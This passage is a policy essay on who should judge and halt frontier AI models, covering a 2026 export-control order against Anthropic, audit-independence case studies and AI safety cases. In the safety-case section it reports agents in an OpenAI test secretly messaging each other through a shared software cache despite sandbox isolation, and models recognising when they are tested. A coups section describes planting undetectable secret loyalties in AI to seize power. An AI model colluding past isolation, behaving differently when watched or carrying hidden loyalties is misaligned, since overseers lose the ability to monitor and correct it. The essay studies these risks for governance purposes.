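Anthropic ran these tests itself, and its first statement had mentioned the finding of minor flaws but not the attack code. But Katie Moussouris, an outside security specialist who was shown Amazon's report by Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter backing the company.

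The closest thing to a neutral technical judge was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre for AI models. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, also pointed to CAISI when asked at a congressional hearing in July who had assessed the risk. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose head signed the order, and the public knows CAISI's opinion of the safeguards only through Anthropic, which built them.

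On the published evidence, Anthropic's technical argument is stronger. Officials may still have acted reasonably on the Friday, when they had an alarming report from a credible source and a developer telling them not to worry. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious financial reason to exaggerate.

### A private letter

The legal basis was as hard to judge as the facts. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately and immediately impose a licence requirement on one company without consulting the public. Kessler told Congress that such letters don't need the sign-off from other departments that an ordinary licence application gets, and that this one had no interagency review.

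Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the government plausibly had the authority, but noted that it had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Someone who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, not the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this counts as releasing technology, because the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions. The essay also points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries but applied it to foreigners from every country. One company sued the government over the order on 23 June.

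Politics is the other reason for suspicion. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk, a label it had never given an American business. When the June order came out, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The order applied only to Anthropic's models, although Jassy had told Bessent he was worried about every frontier developer's models.

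A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was unrelated, and another said that no competitor's model was as dangerous as Mythos. They may be right, but without a published standard or finding, the letter would have looked much the same whether the decision was correct, an honest mistake or an act of revenge.

### A request to OpenAI

Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman wrote that the company didn't consider the process quite optimal. OpenAI had made the model generally available by 9 July. Perez dates the voluntary agreement behind the request to August 2024.

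The delay is evidence against the theory that the administration only wanted to punish Anthropic. But Anthropic got an order, while OpenAI got a request and knew what had happened to the company that said no. When a congressman asked in July how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, Kessler himself said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process. A company can challenge an order in court, but it has very little to challenge once it has agreed to a request.

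### Two ways for a stop to fail

People can fail to use a halting power when it is needed, or use it when it isn't. In the escalator accident at Davis station, nobody pressed the stop button when they should have. Perez adds that anyone can press the button for no reason, and that the sudden halt may injure people.

Who holds the power affects which mistake is more likely. Suppose a dangerous model would do $10 billion of harm, and stopping it in time would prevent the harm but cost $100 million. If we count everyone's losses, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance that the danger is real exceeds 1%. A developer that bears the whole cost of stopping but expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm will wait until the chance exceeds 10%. An official who would take the full blame for a disaster but feels only a tenth of the cost of stopping will act once the chance exceeds 0.1%, and one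 who dislikes the company may even see its losses as a reason to stop the model.

These invented figures illustrate real incentives. A month before the Fable order, Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the companies racing to sell AI also decide whether it is safe. Governments can also be slow to stop a model. The Trump administration's stated aim is American dominance in AI, which gives officials a reason to leave most models running.

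Letting the party that can halt a system also judge the evidence worsens both errors, failing to halt when necessary and halting unnecessarily, because a party with a stake in the outcome can then shift the estimate of the danger as well as the threshold for acting on it. Anthropic had reasons to find the bypass minor, and an administration already angry with the company had reasons to find it grave. If the officials were right, Anthropic refused to make a necessary stop on the Friday. If Anthropic was right, hundreds of millions of users lost a product for nearly three weeks over a trick that worked on older models. Foreign governments and companies also lost Mythos, which they had relied on to defend their networks.

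### Switching off one agent at a time

Lutnick's order was crude because it could address the bypass only by restricting two whole models. A government that could identify individual agents could be more precise. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe a Chinese state system that links each registered agent to a verified person or organisation. Several of these researchers work for bodies that help run the system, and they wrote before its public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026.

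The system splits identifying information between two agencies. The Ministry of Public Security knows the owner's identity but not which agent is theirs, and the State Information Center knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym but not who is behind the pseudonym. To trace an agent to its owner, a legal authority has to compel both. The paper acknowledges that no mathematical safeguard prevents this, so a state that can compel both agencies can identify any owner. The protection is that doing so leaves a record in two places.

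The same infrastructure can also revoke an agent's credentials. If a service checks credentials at every call, a revoked agent loses access at its next request, although services that don't require credentials may still accept it. Revocation might have stopped the deletions halfway through for the bookkeeping firm's customer. But a journalist or a small business could also lose the agent that runs their correspondence or orders, with no public announcement.

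He and colleagues separate what a system's design determines, such as the effort needed to trace someone, from what local law determines, such as the grounds for doing so. The same distinction applies to revocation, where the design determines how quickly an agent stops, but the law has to specify who may order the stop, by what process, and to whom the owner can appeal. The Fable order shows how weak these rules can be even in a country with independent courts. One cabinet member ordered the stop by private letter, and the remedy it offered was to apply to his own department for a licence.

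### Could a small group use this to seize power?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the case for a more extreme worry, that control over AI could let a few people take over a state. Its premise is that seizing power has always required many helpers. Soldiers must follow orders and officials must keep the government running, and a coup can collapse if enough of them refuse. If AI could do those jobs, the plotters wouldn't need to persuade anyone.

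"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three routes to seizing power. Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty that no test detects and that shows itself only later, for instance once the systems control military robots. Or a small group could keep the best AI for itself and use its abilities in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to outmatch everyone else.

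Control over the supervisors would make all three easier. A secret loyalty is much easier to hide if whoever tests the model works for the person who planted it. Anyone who could also halt AI systems could shut down the ones defending other people and keep their own running. The return of Mythos involved a very mild version of this choice. For several days, Lutnick's list determined which outside organisations had access to an exceptionally powerful hacking tool. Nothing suggests that he meant to seize power, but his list shows how easily someone who can stop a model can end up deciding who gets to keep using it.

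The argument depends on AI that is broadly more capable than people, which doesn't yet exist, and on governments and companies giving that AI the jobs that matter. In 2026 they still need people. Lutnick had to rely on Anthropic's staff to carry out his order, and in July more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies publicly called for an international capacity to slow automated AI research. A company that had automated most of its research would have fewer people who could object or tell a journalist. It would also be easier for a government to take over, since a walkout would no longer cripple it.

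Several things could stop the plotters. AI might improve gradually at many companies at once, so that no group gets far enough ahead. Armies could refuse to buy systems they hadn't tested themselves. Cheap AI auditors might find hidden loyalties that human inspectors would miss. The plotters could also lose control of their own systems, but that would give everyone else little reassurance.

The first answer seems the strongest, but it depends on competition surviving, and someone who misused the power to halt AI systems could end that competition. As a remedy, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to share their most capable systems with several parties, but this would give a tool like Mythos more chances to leak. Their argument doesn't establish how likely a coup is, but it is a good reason to settle who controls the supervisors before AI has replaced the people who might refuse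 an order.

### What concentration has going for it

Developers have much of the relevant expertise. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. When officials wanted the bypass closed, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. An outside judge without that knowledge might halt the wrong thing. But Amazon found the bypass, so Anthropic doesn't have all the relevant knowledge, and a developer that knows how to repair a model isn't necessarily the right party to judge whether it needs repair.

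Secrecy is also sometimes necessary. Publishing a working bypass would give it to any criminal who wanted it, so the government couldn't have made its full case publicly on the Friday evening. That justifies keeping the details from the public, but not from Anthropic, which already had Amazon's report and had to guess that the report was the evidence against it.

A single decision-maker is also easier to hold responsible than a group whose members can blame each other. Lutnick's name was on the letter, and five weeks later members of Congress could question Kessler about it. But it is hard to hold someone responsible for a decision without knowing the reasons for it, and they got limited answers. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but wouldn't confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained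 that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

The best argument for letting one party both judge and halt is speed. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes the view that, if officials believed foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities, it was cautious to stop access first and argue about the technical merits afterwards. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Mowshowitz says there was no real bypass and calls the episode about as stupid as it could have been, but he still wants the White House to be able to demand that a model come offline, and to receive some deference if it asserts an emergency. He also thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked.

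That seems right for the first night, when a mistaken stop would have lost Anthropic a weekend's business and a mistaken delay might have done much more harm. But it is a poor argument when applied to the weeks that followed, because by Monday 15 June Anthropic's engineers were at the Commerce Department to discuss the evidence, and there was time to have someone who hadn't signed the order judge it.

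## Does a verdict depend on who appoints and pays the judge?

Someone other than Lutnick could have reviewed the evidence against Fable. But a reviewer picked and paid by the Commerce Department, or by Anthropic, would have had a reason to agree with whoever hired them. Researchers can test whether such incentives change verdicts, and the best test so far concerned factory smoke and wastewater in western India.

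### The same auditors under two sets of rules

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to send the regulator a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants in its air and water. The High Court, which created the system, added seemingly reasonable safeguards. Auditors had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report.

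The regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The old rules continued to apply to 240 of them, and the other 233 got four changes:

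- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The fee came from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

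Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, which showed how much the auditors there were making up. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, with 73% in a narrow band just below it, but the colleges found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings wrongly showed a plant meeting the limit.

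The four changes cut false passes by about 80%, but auditors under the new rules still put 39% of particle readings in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14% for the colleges.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules, so better auditors do not explain the difference.

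About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cleaner water. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. This makes sense because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, so they had the most to lose from an honest audit. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine.

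The Gujarat experiment can't isolate the effect of any one of its four changes, because every treated plant got all four. Central payment might have done little without random assignment, since a plant could still have shopped around for a lenient auditor. There is some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus, which started a year after the other changes. Reported pollution at the treated plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the bonus began, but something else could have changed at the same time. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that paying AI evaluators from a common fund would, on its own, make them honest.

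### When the client can leave

Enron, an energy trading company, chose and paid Arthur Andersen to audit its accounts. A private board set the accounting standards, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could act against a company that broke them, but both relied on Andersen to say whether Enron's accounts followed them. Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. It had also charged for advice on some of the partnerships that Enron used to hide its losses and debts.

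In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, had been objecting to Enron's methods, and Andersen took him off the account after Enron complained. Enron filed for bankruptcy that December, and Andersen collapsed the following year.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) draws the lesson that financial dependence undermines oversight. One scandal can't establish that, since plenty of auditors with valuable clients refuse to sign false accounts. But Duflo and colleagues cite more systematic evidence from a comparison of two credit rating agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies pay one agency, and investors pay the other. The ratings differed more when the agency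 paid by the companies had more business to lose.

Before Enron, American accounting firms reviewed each other's work, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review at about the time Enron collapsed. In 2002 Congress created an oversight board to inspect samples of the big firms' audits, with members appointed by the SEC. Congress also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and gave the choice of auditor to a committee of each company's independent directors. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted companies to have to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't agree.

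The reform therefore added something like Gujarat's repeat readings, but the company still paid an auditor chosen by its own directors. The results are mixed. In 2023 the board's inspectors found serious gaps in 46% of the audits they examined, though they deliberately select many of the riskier ones.

Public supervisors can have the same problem. Until 2011, the US Office of Thrift Supervision supervised savings banks and was funded by the fees they paid. A bank could change its legal form and move to another regulator, taking its fees with it. Countrywide, a mortgage lender, switched to the office in 2007, and Washington Mutual provided more than a tenth of the office's revenue. In 2008, Washington Mutual failed and Countrywide had to sell itself. Congress later abolished the office.

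Being paid by those it supervises doesn't always corrupt a supervisor, though. In 1865 a boiler explosion killed someone at a German brewery, and more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie trace today's TÜV companies, which inspect cars and medical devices, to that association. Rosenbacke and colleagues give a similar example. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread, published what it found, and suspended or expelled those that failed.

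In both associations, the members who paid for the inspections also stood to lose if another member's business went wrong. A brewer might have wanted a lenient inspection of his own boiler, but not of his neighbour's. AI developers have a weaker interest in seeing each other strictly inspected. One company's disaster could bring tougher laws on all of them, but they don't insure each other, and they can gain customers when a rival fails.

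### When the judge works for the company

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses aircraft in the United States, has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its checking. For decades it appointed these engineers individually. From 2009, Boeing ran a certification unit on the agency's behalf, and the engineers were chosen by Boeing and reported to its managers. An FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw the unit's staff of about 1,500. The FAA still set the standards and could ground an aircraft, but Boeing's unit did much of the evaluating and approved many of the results.

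The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made it much more powerful during testing in 2016, and key FAA certification engineers didn't learn of the change. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the unit's staff who answered said they had felt undue pressure. A faulty sensor reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the crashes.

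The FAA staff who kept part of the work lacked the same information, so delegation wasn't the only cause. The agency also had a chance to ground the MAX after the first crash. It estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about fifteen more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. When the FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, China, the EU and many others had already done so.

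In 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say over who serves in a manufacturer's certification unit and made it illegal for the manufacturer's managers to interfere with the unit's members. It still let the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers. The FAA's acting head had told senators in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The agency also took back the final check on each new Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, and in September 2025 it let Boeing resume part of that work.

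Like these engineers, the internal specialists who write Anthropic's Risk Reports or sit on OpenAI's safety group know the product well, and their employer controls their careers. But Boeing's engineers applied a public agency's rules even before the reform, while an AI company's specialists mostly apply the company's own.

### Splitting the promoter from the regulator

A 1954 law gave the US Atomic Energy Commission a different conflict of interest by requiring it both to encourage a nuclear power industry and to protect the public from that industry's accidents. The commission wrote the safety rules, decided on licences and could shut down a reactor. In 1961 it gave its licensing staff a separate chain of command, but safety research stayed with the division that developed reactors. The licensing staff therefore depended on that division for much of their evidence about whether a reactor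 was safe.

In public hearings that began in 1972, the Atomic Energy Commission had to defend its rules for the emergency systems that cool a reactor's core when a pipe breaks. Engineers from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the rules, and some complained that headquarters had discouraged them from saying so. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over development. The split was partly for safety and partly because, after the oil crisis, the government wanted one agency to develop every source of energy.

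The new regulator inherited the old one's licensing staff and many of its habits. The staff's view of their job took much longer to change than the few months needed to split the organisation. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the presidential commission that investigated found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the regulator's work.

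Reactor owners now pay most of the regulator's budget through compulsory fees. They can't switch to another regulator, so the fees give them much less influence than Enron had over Andersen. But the president appoints the commissioners. In June 2025 Donald Trump, who wants many more reactors built, dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, who said that Trump had given no cause. The 1974 split protects the safety staff from colleagues who promote reactors, but protects them less from a president who does. CAISI, the centre that tests AI models for the US government, lacks even the 1974 protection because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main task is to promote American business.

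### Inspectors who work at the bank

Anthropic cites resident bank examiners as a model for METR's role but concedes that the comparison isn't perfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

Rosenbacke and colleagues write in one passage that banks don't pay their supervisor, and in another that a levy may fund it. Each description fits some supervisors. The Federal Reserve is funded mainly by income from its own investments, while the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, charges them compulsory fees. A bank can't reduce such a fee because an examiner was strict. But this protection weakens if the bank can switch regulators, as the savings banks showed.

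Teams of examiners monitor the largest American banks all year, reading internal reports and questioning staff. An examiner with a concern starts by asking about it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the bank's board may get a written "matter requiring attention", with a deadline. After that the regulator can negotiate an agreement, issue a public order, block dividends, impose fines or remove executives. As a last resort the authorities can close the bank. Banks take an examiner's question seriously because they know what can follow. Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that everyone knows the next step in advance, and that supervisors use the lower steps a thousand times for every use of the top one.

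Examiners who spend years at the same bank may come to see things as the bank does. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's affairs can't remain impartial even if they try. Regulators therefore rotate examiners between banks.

Politicians can also make it harder for supervisors to escalate their concerns. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked US regulators to scrap recent policies that set a higher threshold for criticising a bank and for escalating that criticism. She fears the policies will hinder oversight just as AI is making cyberattacks more dangerous.

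The collapse of Credit Suisse shows that a supervisor can have money, access and strong powers and still fail to prevent a bank's collapse. FINMA, the Swiss bank regulator, is funded by compulsory fees and levies. It could demand more capital from Credit Suisse, restrict its business or withdraw its licence. Between 2018 and 2022 it made 108 on-site reviews of the bank and listed 382 problems to correct, 113 of them rated high or critical. It also completed several enforcement cases. The bank still lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 when Archegos, an investment firm it had lent to, collapsed. Customers withdrew more than 110 billion francs in the last quarter of 2022, and over a weekend in March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged a sale to its rival UBS.

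FINMA said afterwards that it had reached the limits of its legal powers, and it asked for more, including the power to fine banks. A parliamentary inquiry mainly blamed Credit Suisse's managers, but it also criticised FINMA for having relaxed the bank's capital requirements. A third plausible explanation is that withdrawing the licence of a bank that size could have set off the panic FINMA wanted to avoid, so the threat wasn't very credible. Swiss banks also choose and pay the audit firms that do much of FINMA's routine checking, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

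A government that could only withdraw an AI model from an entire market would face a similar problem, because the developer would doubt the threat more as more hospitals and banks came to rely on the model. A supervisor that could first restrict one dangerous use, or delay one training run, could act without cutting off every hospital and bank that used the model.

### Three kinds of independence

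NASA's rules for checking critical software distinguish three kinds of independence. Technical independence means the checkers didn't build the software, form their own understanding of the problem, and choose their own methods. Otherwise they are likely to share the developers' blind spots. Managerial independence means the checkers' own managers decide what to examine and when, and can report the findings without the developers' permission. Financial independence means someone outside the development team controls the budget, so the team can't weaken an unwelcome check by cutting its funding.

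After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investigators found that the shuttle programme's safety staff relied on the programme they were overseeing for their resources. The investigators recommended a separate technical authority funded directly by NASA headquarters.

The three tests give quite different results for the supervisors discussed so far.

| Supervisor | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
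|---|---|---|---|
| Andersen at Enron | Its own methods, but it had advised on deals it then audited | Its own managers, who removed a critic after the client complained | The client paid and could leave |
| Boeing's certification unit | Boeing engineers, working from Boeing's data | Reported to Boeing managers | On Boeing's payroll |
| FINMA at Credit Suisse | Its own staff, plus audit firms that the bank hired | Its own managers, with power to give orders | Compulsory fees and levies |
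| METR at Anthropic | Its own methods, on data and systems Anthropic provides | Its own managers; Anthropic can redact and can withdraw access | No fee, but free use of models |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Its own methods, on models OpenAI agreed to | OpenAI approves each member of the team | No fee, but OpenAI supplies computing and equipment |

METR is far more financially independent than Andersen was. Accenture is less so than METR. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although Anthropic says pooled or government money would be preferable. Both AI evaluators in the table also depend on the developer for access. NASA takes access for granted in its list because it can order a project to hand over its code.

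### Could the Gujarat rules work for AI?

Specialisation is a bigger obstacle to assigning AI evaluators at random than their small number. The field has a few dozen organisations, which is comparable to the 42 audit firms the Gujarat experiment used in its first year and the 34 in its second. Any certified team in Gujarat could take a standard reading, but SecureBio specialises in biology and Goodfire in the inner workings of models, so a random draw might well send the wrong one. A regulator could draw at random within each speciality, but it would often have only two or three organisations to draw from.

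More money would help only up to a point. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and two months later it placed six people at Anthropic. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the bank comparison counts against Anthropic. Large banks get teams of resident examiners with decades of practice behind them, he argued, whereas six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. His employer sells security services, so he may be inclined to find a problem, but his point about the workload is fair. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, itself calls on governments and industry to enlarge the pool of evaluators by setting standards for them and ensuring they have funding and access.

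Repeat readings would be harder to copy in AI oversight. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutants at the same outlet with the same technology, usually within about ten days. If the readings repeatedly differed by a wide margin, somebody was probably lying or careless. Parts of an AI evaluation can be checked in a similar way, for instance by rerunning a benchmark or recounting how often a monitor was switched off. But when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it found that much of the evidence it couldn't publish had several plausible interpretations. A second team could honestly reach a different answer from the same evidence. An accuracy bonus that rewarded agreement between the two teams might teach evaluators to guess what the other team would write.

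Secrecy makes a second opinion even harder to get. According to Clubic, the METR team at Anthropic works separately even from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, and those colleagues can't see its work. Anthropic generally withholds model architecture because the evaluators may also work for other AI companies. The worry about leaks is reasonable, but evaluators who have worked at several developers are also the ones who can tell whether a company's practices are unusual. Bank examiners handle the same conflict under laws that punish them for leaking a bank's secrets. A similar law for AI evaluators would leave developers less excuse to keep a second team out.

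People move between developers and evaluators, and many take shares with them. Koivula and Tlaie point out that AI companies' staff usually can't sell their shares for some time, so a researcher who leaves to become an evaluator may still profit from the success of the company under review. Anthropic's rule against holding its shares doesn't remove the prospect of a future job, which may matter more when a developer can pay several times what a nonprofit can. In American banking, a senior examiner must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they examined. That seems a modest restriction, although in such a small field even one year could deter good people. Hoping for a job doesn't necessarily make an evaluator lenient, since finding a flaw that everybody else missed is a good way to get noticed.

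AI development also moves faster than anything these supervisors had to keep up with. A bank's bad loans are usually still there when the examiner returns, but by the time METR published its November review, Anthropic had released newer models than those the review covered. A late re-check can still keep evaluators honest if they expect to need work the next year, as it may have done in Gujarat. But it can't stop a release that has already happened, so a quick first ruling would have to come from someone already inside the company.

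Pollution in Gujarat fell because the regulator acted on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants. If it had only filed the reports, honest auditors would have described the pollution more accurately without reducing it.

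## How much does a safety assessment prove when the assessed company controls it?

Anyone who relies on an assessment to cut off a factory's electricity or let a company release an AI model has to decide how much it proves. AI developers have begun to present their assessments as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety-critical industries used such arguments long before anybody applied them to AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

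### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose the bookkeeping firm has to make a safety case before its agent goes back to work. The claim is that the agent won't delete a record the firm must keep. The argument is that the agent can delete only files on a list, and that an employee checks each list against the customers' contracts. The evidence might be the agent's permission settings, a month of logs, and a trial in which somebody slipped protected files onto a list to see if the employee noticed. The claim could be false even if all this evidence is accurate, for instance if the argument leaves out a second program that automatically empties old folders.

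OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

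Judging by the guidelines, such a case might claim that the agents in a training run won't harm anyone outside the company. The company would argue that training shouldn't reward cheating, that a sandbox (a closed computing environment) should hold any agent that misbehaves anyway, and that a live monitor should catch whatever gets past the sandbox and pause the run. For evidence, the company would attack its own sandboxes using partly trained models and keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

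The Hugging Face incident shows how an argument like this can fail. The agents in OpenAI's test were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they all installed software from the same internal repository and could leave each other messages in its cache using only their permissions for installing software, which they did. A test of whether each sandbox blocked the open internet could have missed this channel. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz says he would be far happier if OpenAI did everything in its guidelines, but he worries about arguments that work through a list of known risks. He doubts that even the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

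### Where control enters

The assessed company first chooses what the assessment must show. OpenAI's September guidelines covered reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model by staff or customers, so a developer could satisfy all of them without showing that its model was safe to use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, described safety reviews at the research, internal use and release stages. These reviews cover more, but OpenAI still writes the claim it has to defend at each stage.

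The assessed company also sets the test conditions, including which version of the model to test and which safeguards to leave on. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that test results are hard to extend beyond the settings of the test. Some models also recognise when they are being tested. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that his field is losing the ability to evaluate models when they believe nobody is watching. OpenAI's guidelines would have developers track this problem and stop a run if it becomes too serious, but each developer would set its own threshold for stopping.

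The choice of pass mark can matter even when the company proposes it in public. Late in 2026 OpenAI suggested that the industry agree limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and require extra proof of safeguards before a model crosses one. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch story, reports that OpenAI published its models' scores to help build a common measure. But the scores come from OpenAI's internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their scores, and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without its perplexity score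 changing.

The company then decides which evidence to release. A developer can run fifty tests and publish only the forty whose results it likes, without publishing anything false. NPR found that the reports released with new models often give little detail on how the developer reached its results.

Finally, someone has to rule on the case. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the September guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist give approval. He would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management. OpenAI's November post says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee. "May" appears to let OpenAI decide which rulings are reviewed.

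A company can make all of these choices in good faith. Somebody has to make them, and the developer often knows the system best. But one party makes them all, and it usually benefits if the system passes.

### What a pass is worth

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose one AI system in five is unsafe, and an honest reviewer fails 80% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. Out of 100 systems, 20 are unsafe, and the reviewer passes 4 of them. The other 80 are safe, and the reviewer passes 72. A pass therefore leaves a chance of 4 in 76, or 5.3%, that the system is unsafe, compared with 20% before the review. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the same result:

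P(unsafe, given a pass) = (0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.04 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 5.3%

Each 0.2 × 0.2 is the share of systems that are unsafe (0.2) multiplied by the chance that an unsafe system passes (also 0.2). The 0.8 × 0.9 is the share of systems that are safe (0.8) multiplied by the chance that a safe system passes (0.9).

Now suppose the company suppresses half of the failing verdicts, perhaps by moving the pass mark or having the failed test ruled out of scope, so that those systems appear to have passed. Another 8 unsafe systems and 4 safe ones now count as passes, and the chance that a passed system is unsafe rises to 12 in 88, or 13.6%. If the company suppresses every failing verdict, all 100 systems pass and the chance is 20%, the same as before the review.

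A company can weaken an assessment about as much by limiting the reviewer's access as by suppressing verdicts. If the reviewer then catches only 40% of unsafe systems, a system that passes still has a 14.3% chance of being unsafe, slightly higher than if the company had suppressed half the failing verdicts of a well-informed reviewer.

| What the company does | Unsafe systems that pass (of 20) | Safe systems that pass (of 80) | Chance that a passed system is unsafe |
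|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 72 | 5.3% |
| Suppresses half of failing verdicts | 12 | 76 | 13.6% |
| Limits access, so the reviewer catches 40% of unsafe systems | 12 | 72 | 14.3% |
| Suppresses all failing verdicts | 20 | 80 | 20% |

Nobody knows the real figures for frontier models, and a reader who thinks most models are dangerous will start from a higher number than one in five. But the strength of a pass as evidence of safety doesn't depend on that starting number. With an honest review, a safe system is 4.5 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. When the company suppresses half the failures, the ratio falls to about 1.6, and when it suppresses all of them, safe and unsafe systems are equally likely to pass.

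In the example, two-thirds of the systems that the reviewer fails are unsafe, and this remains true of the published failures even if the company suppresses half of all failures at random. Company control should therefore make readers much more sceptical of good news than of bad news. METR's public doubt about whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for automated research deserves nearly full weight, even though METR depended on Anthropic for the data.

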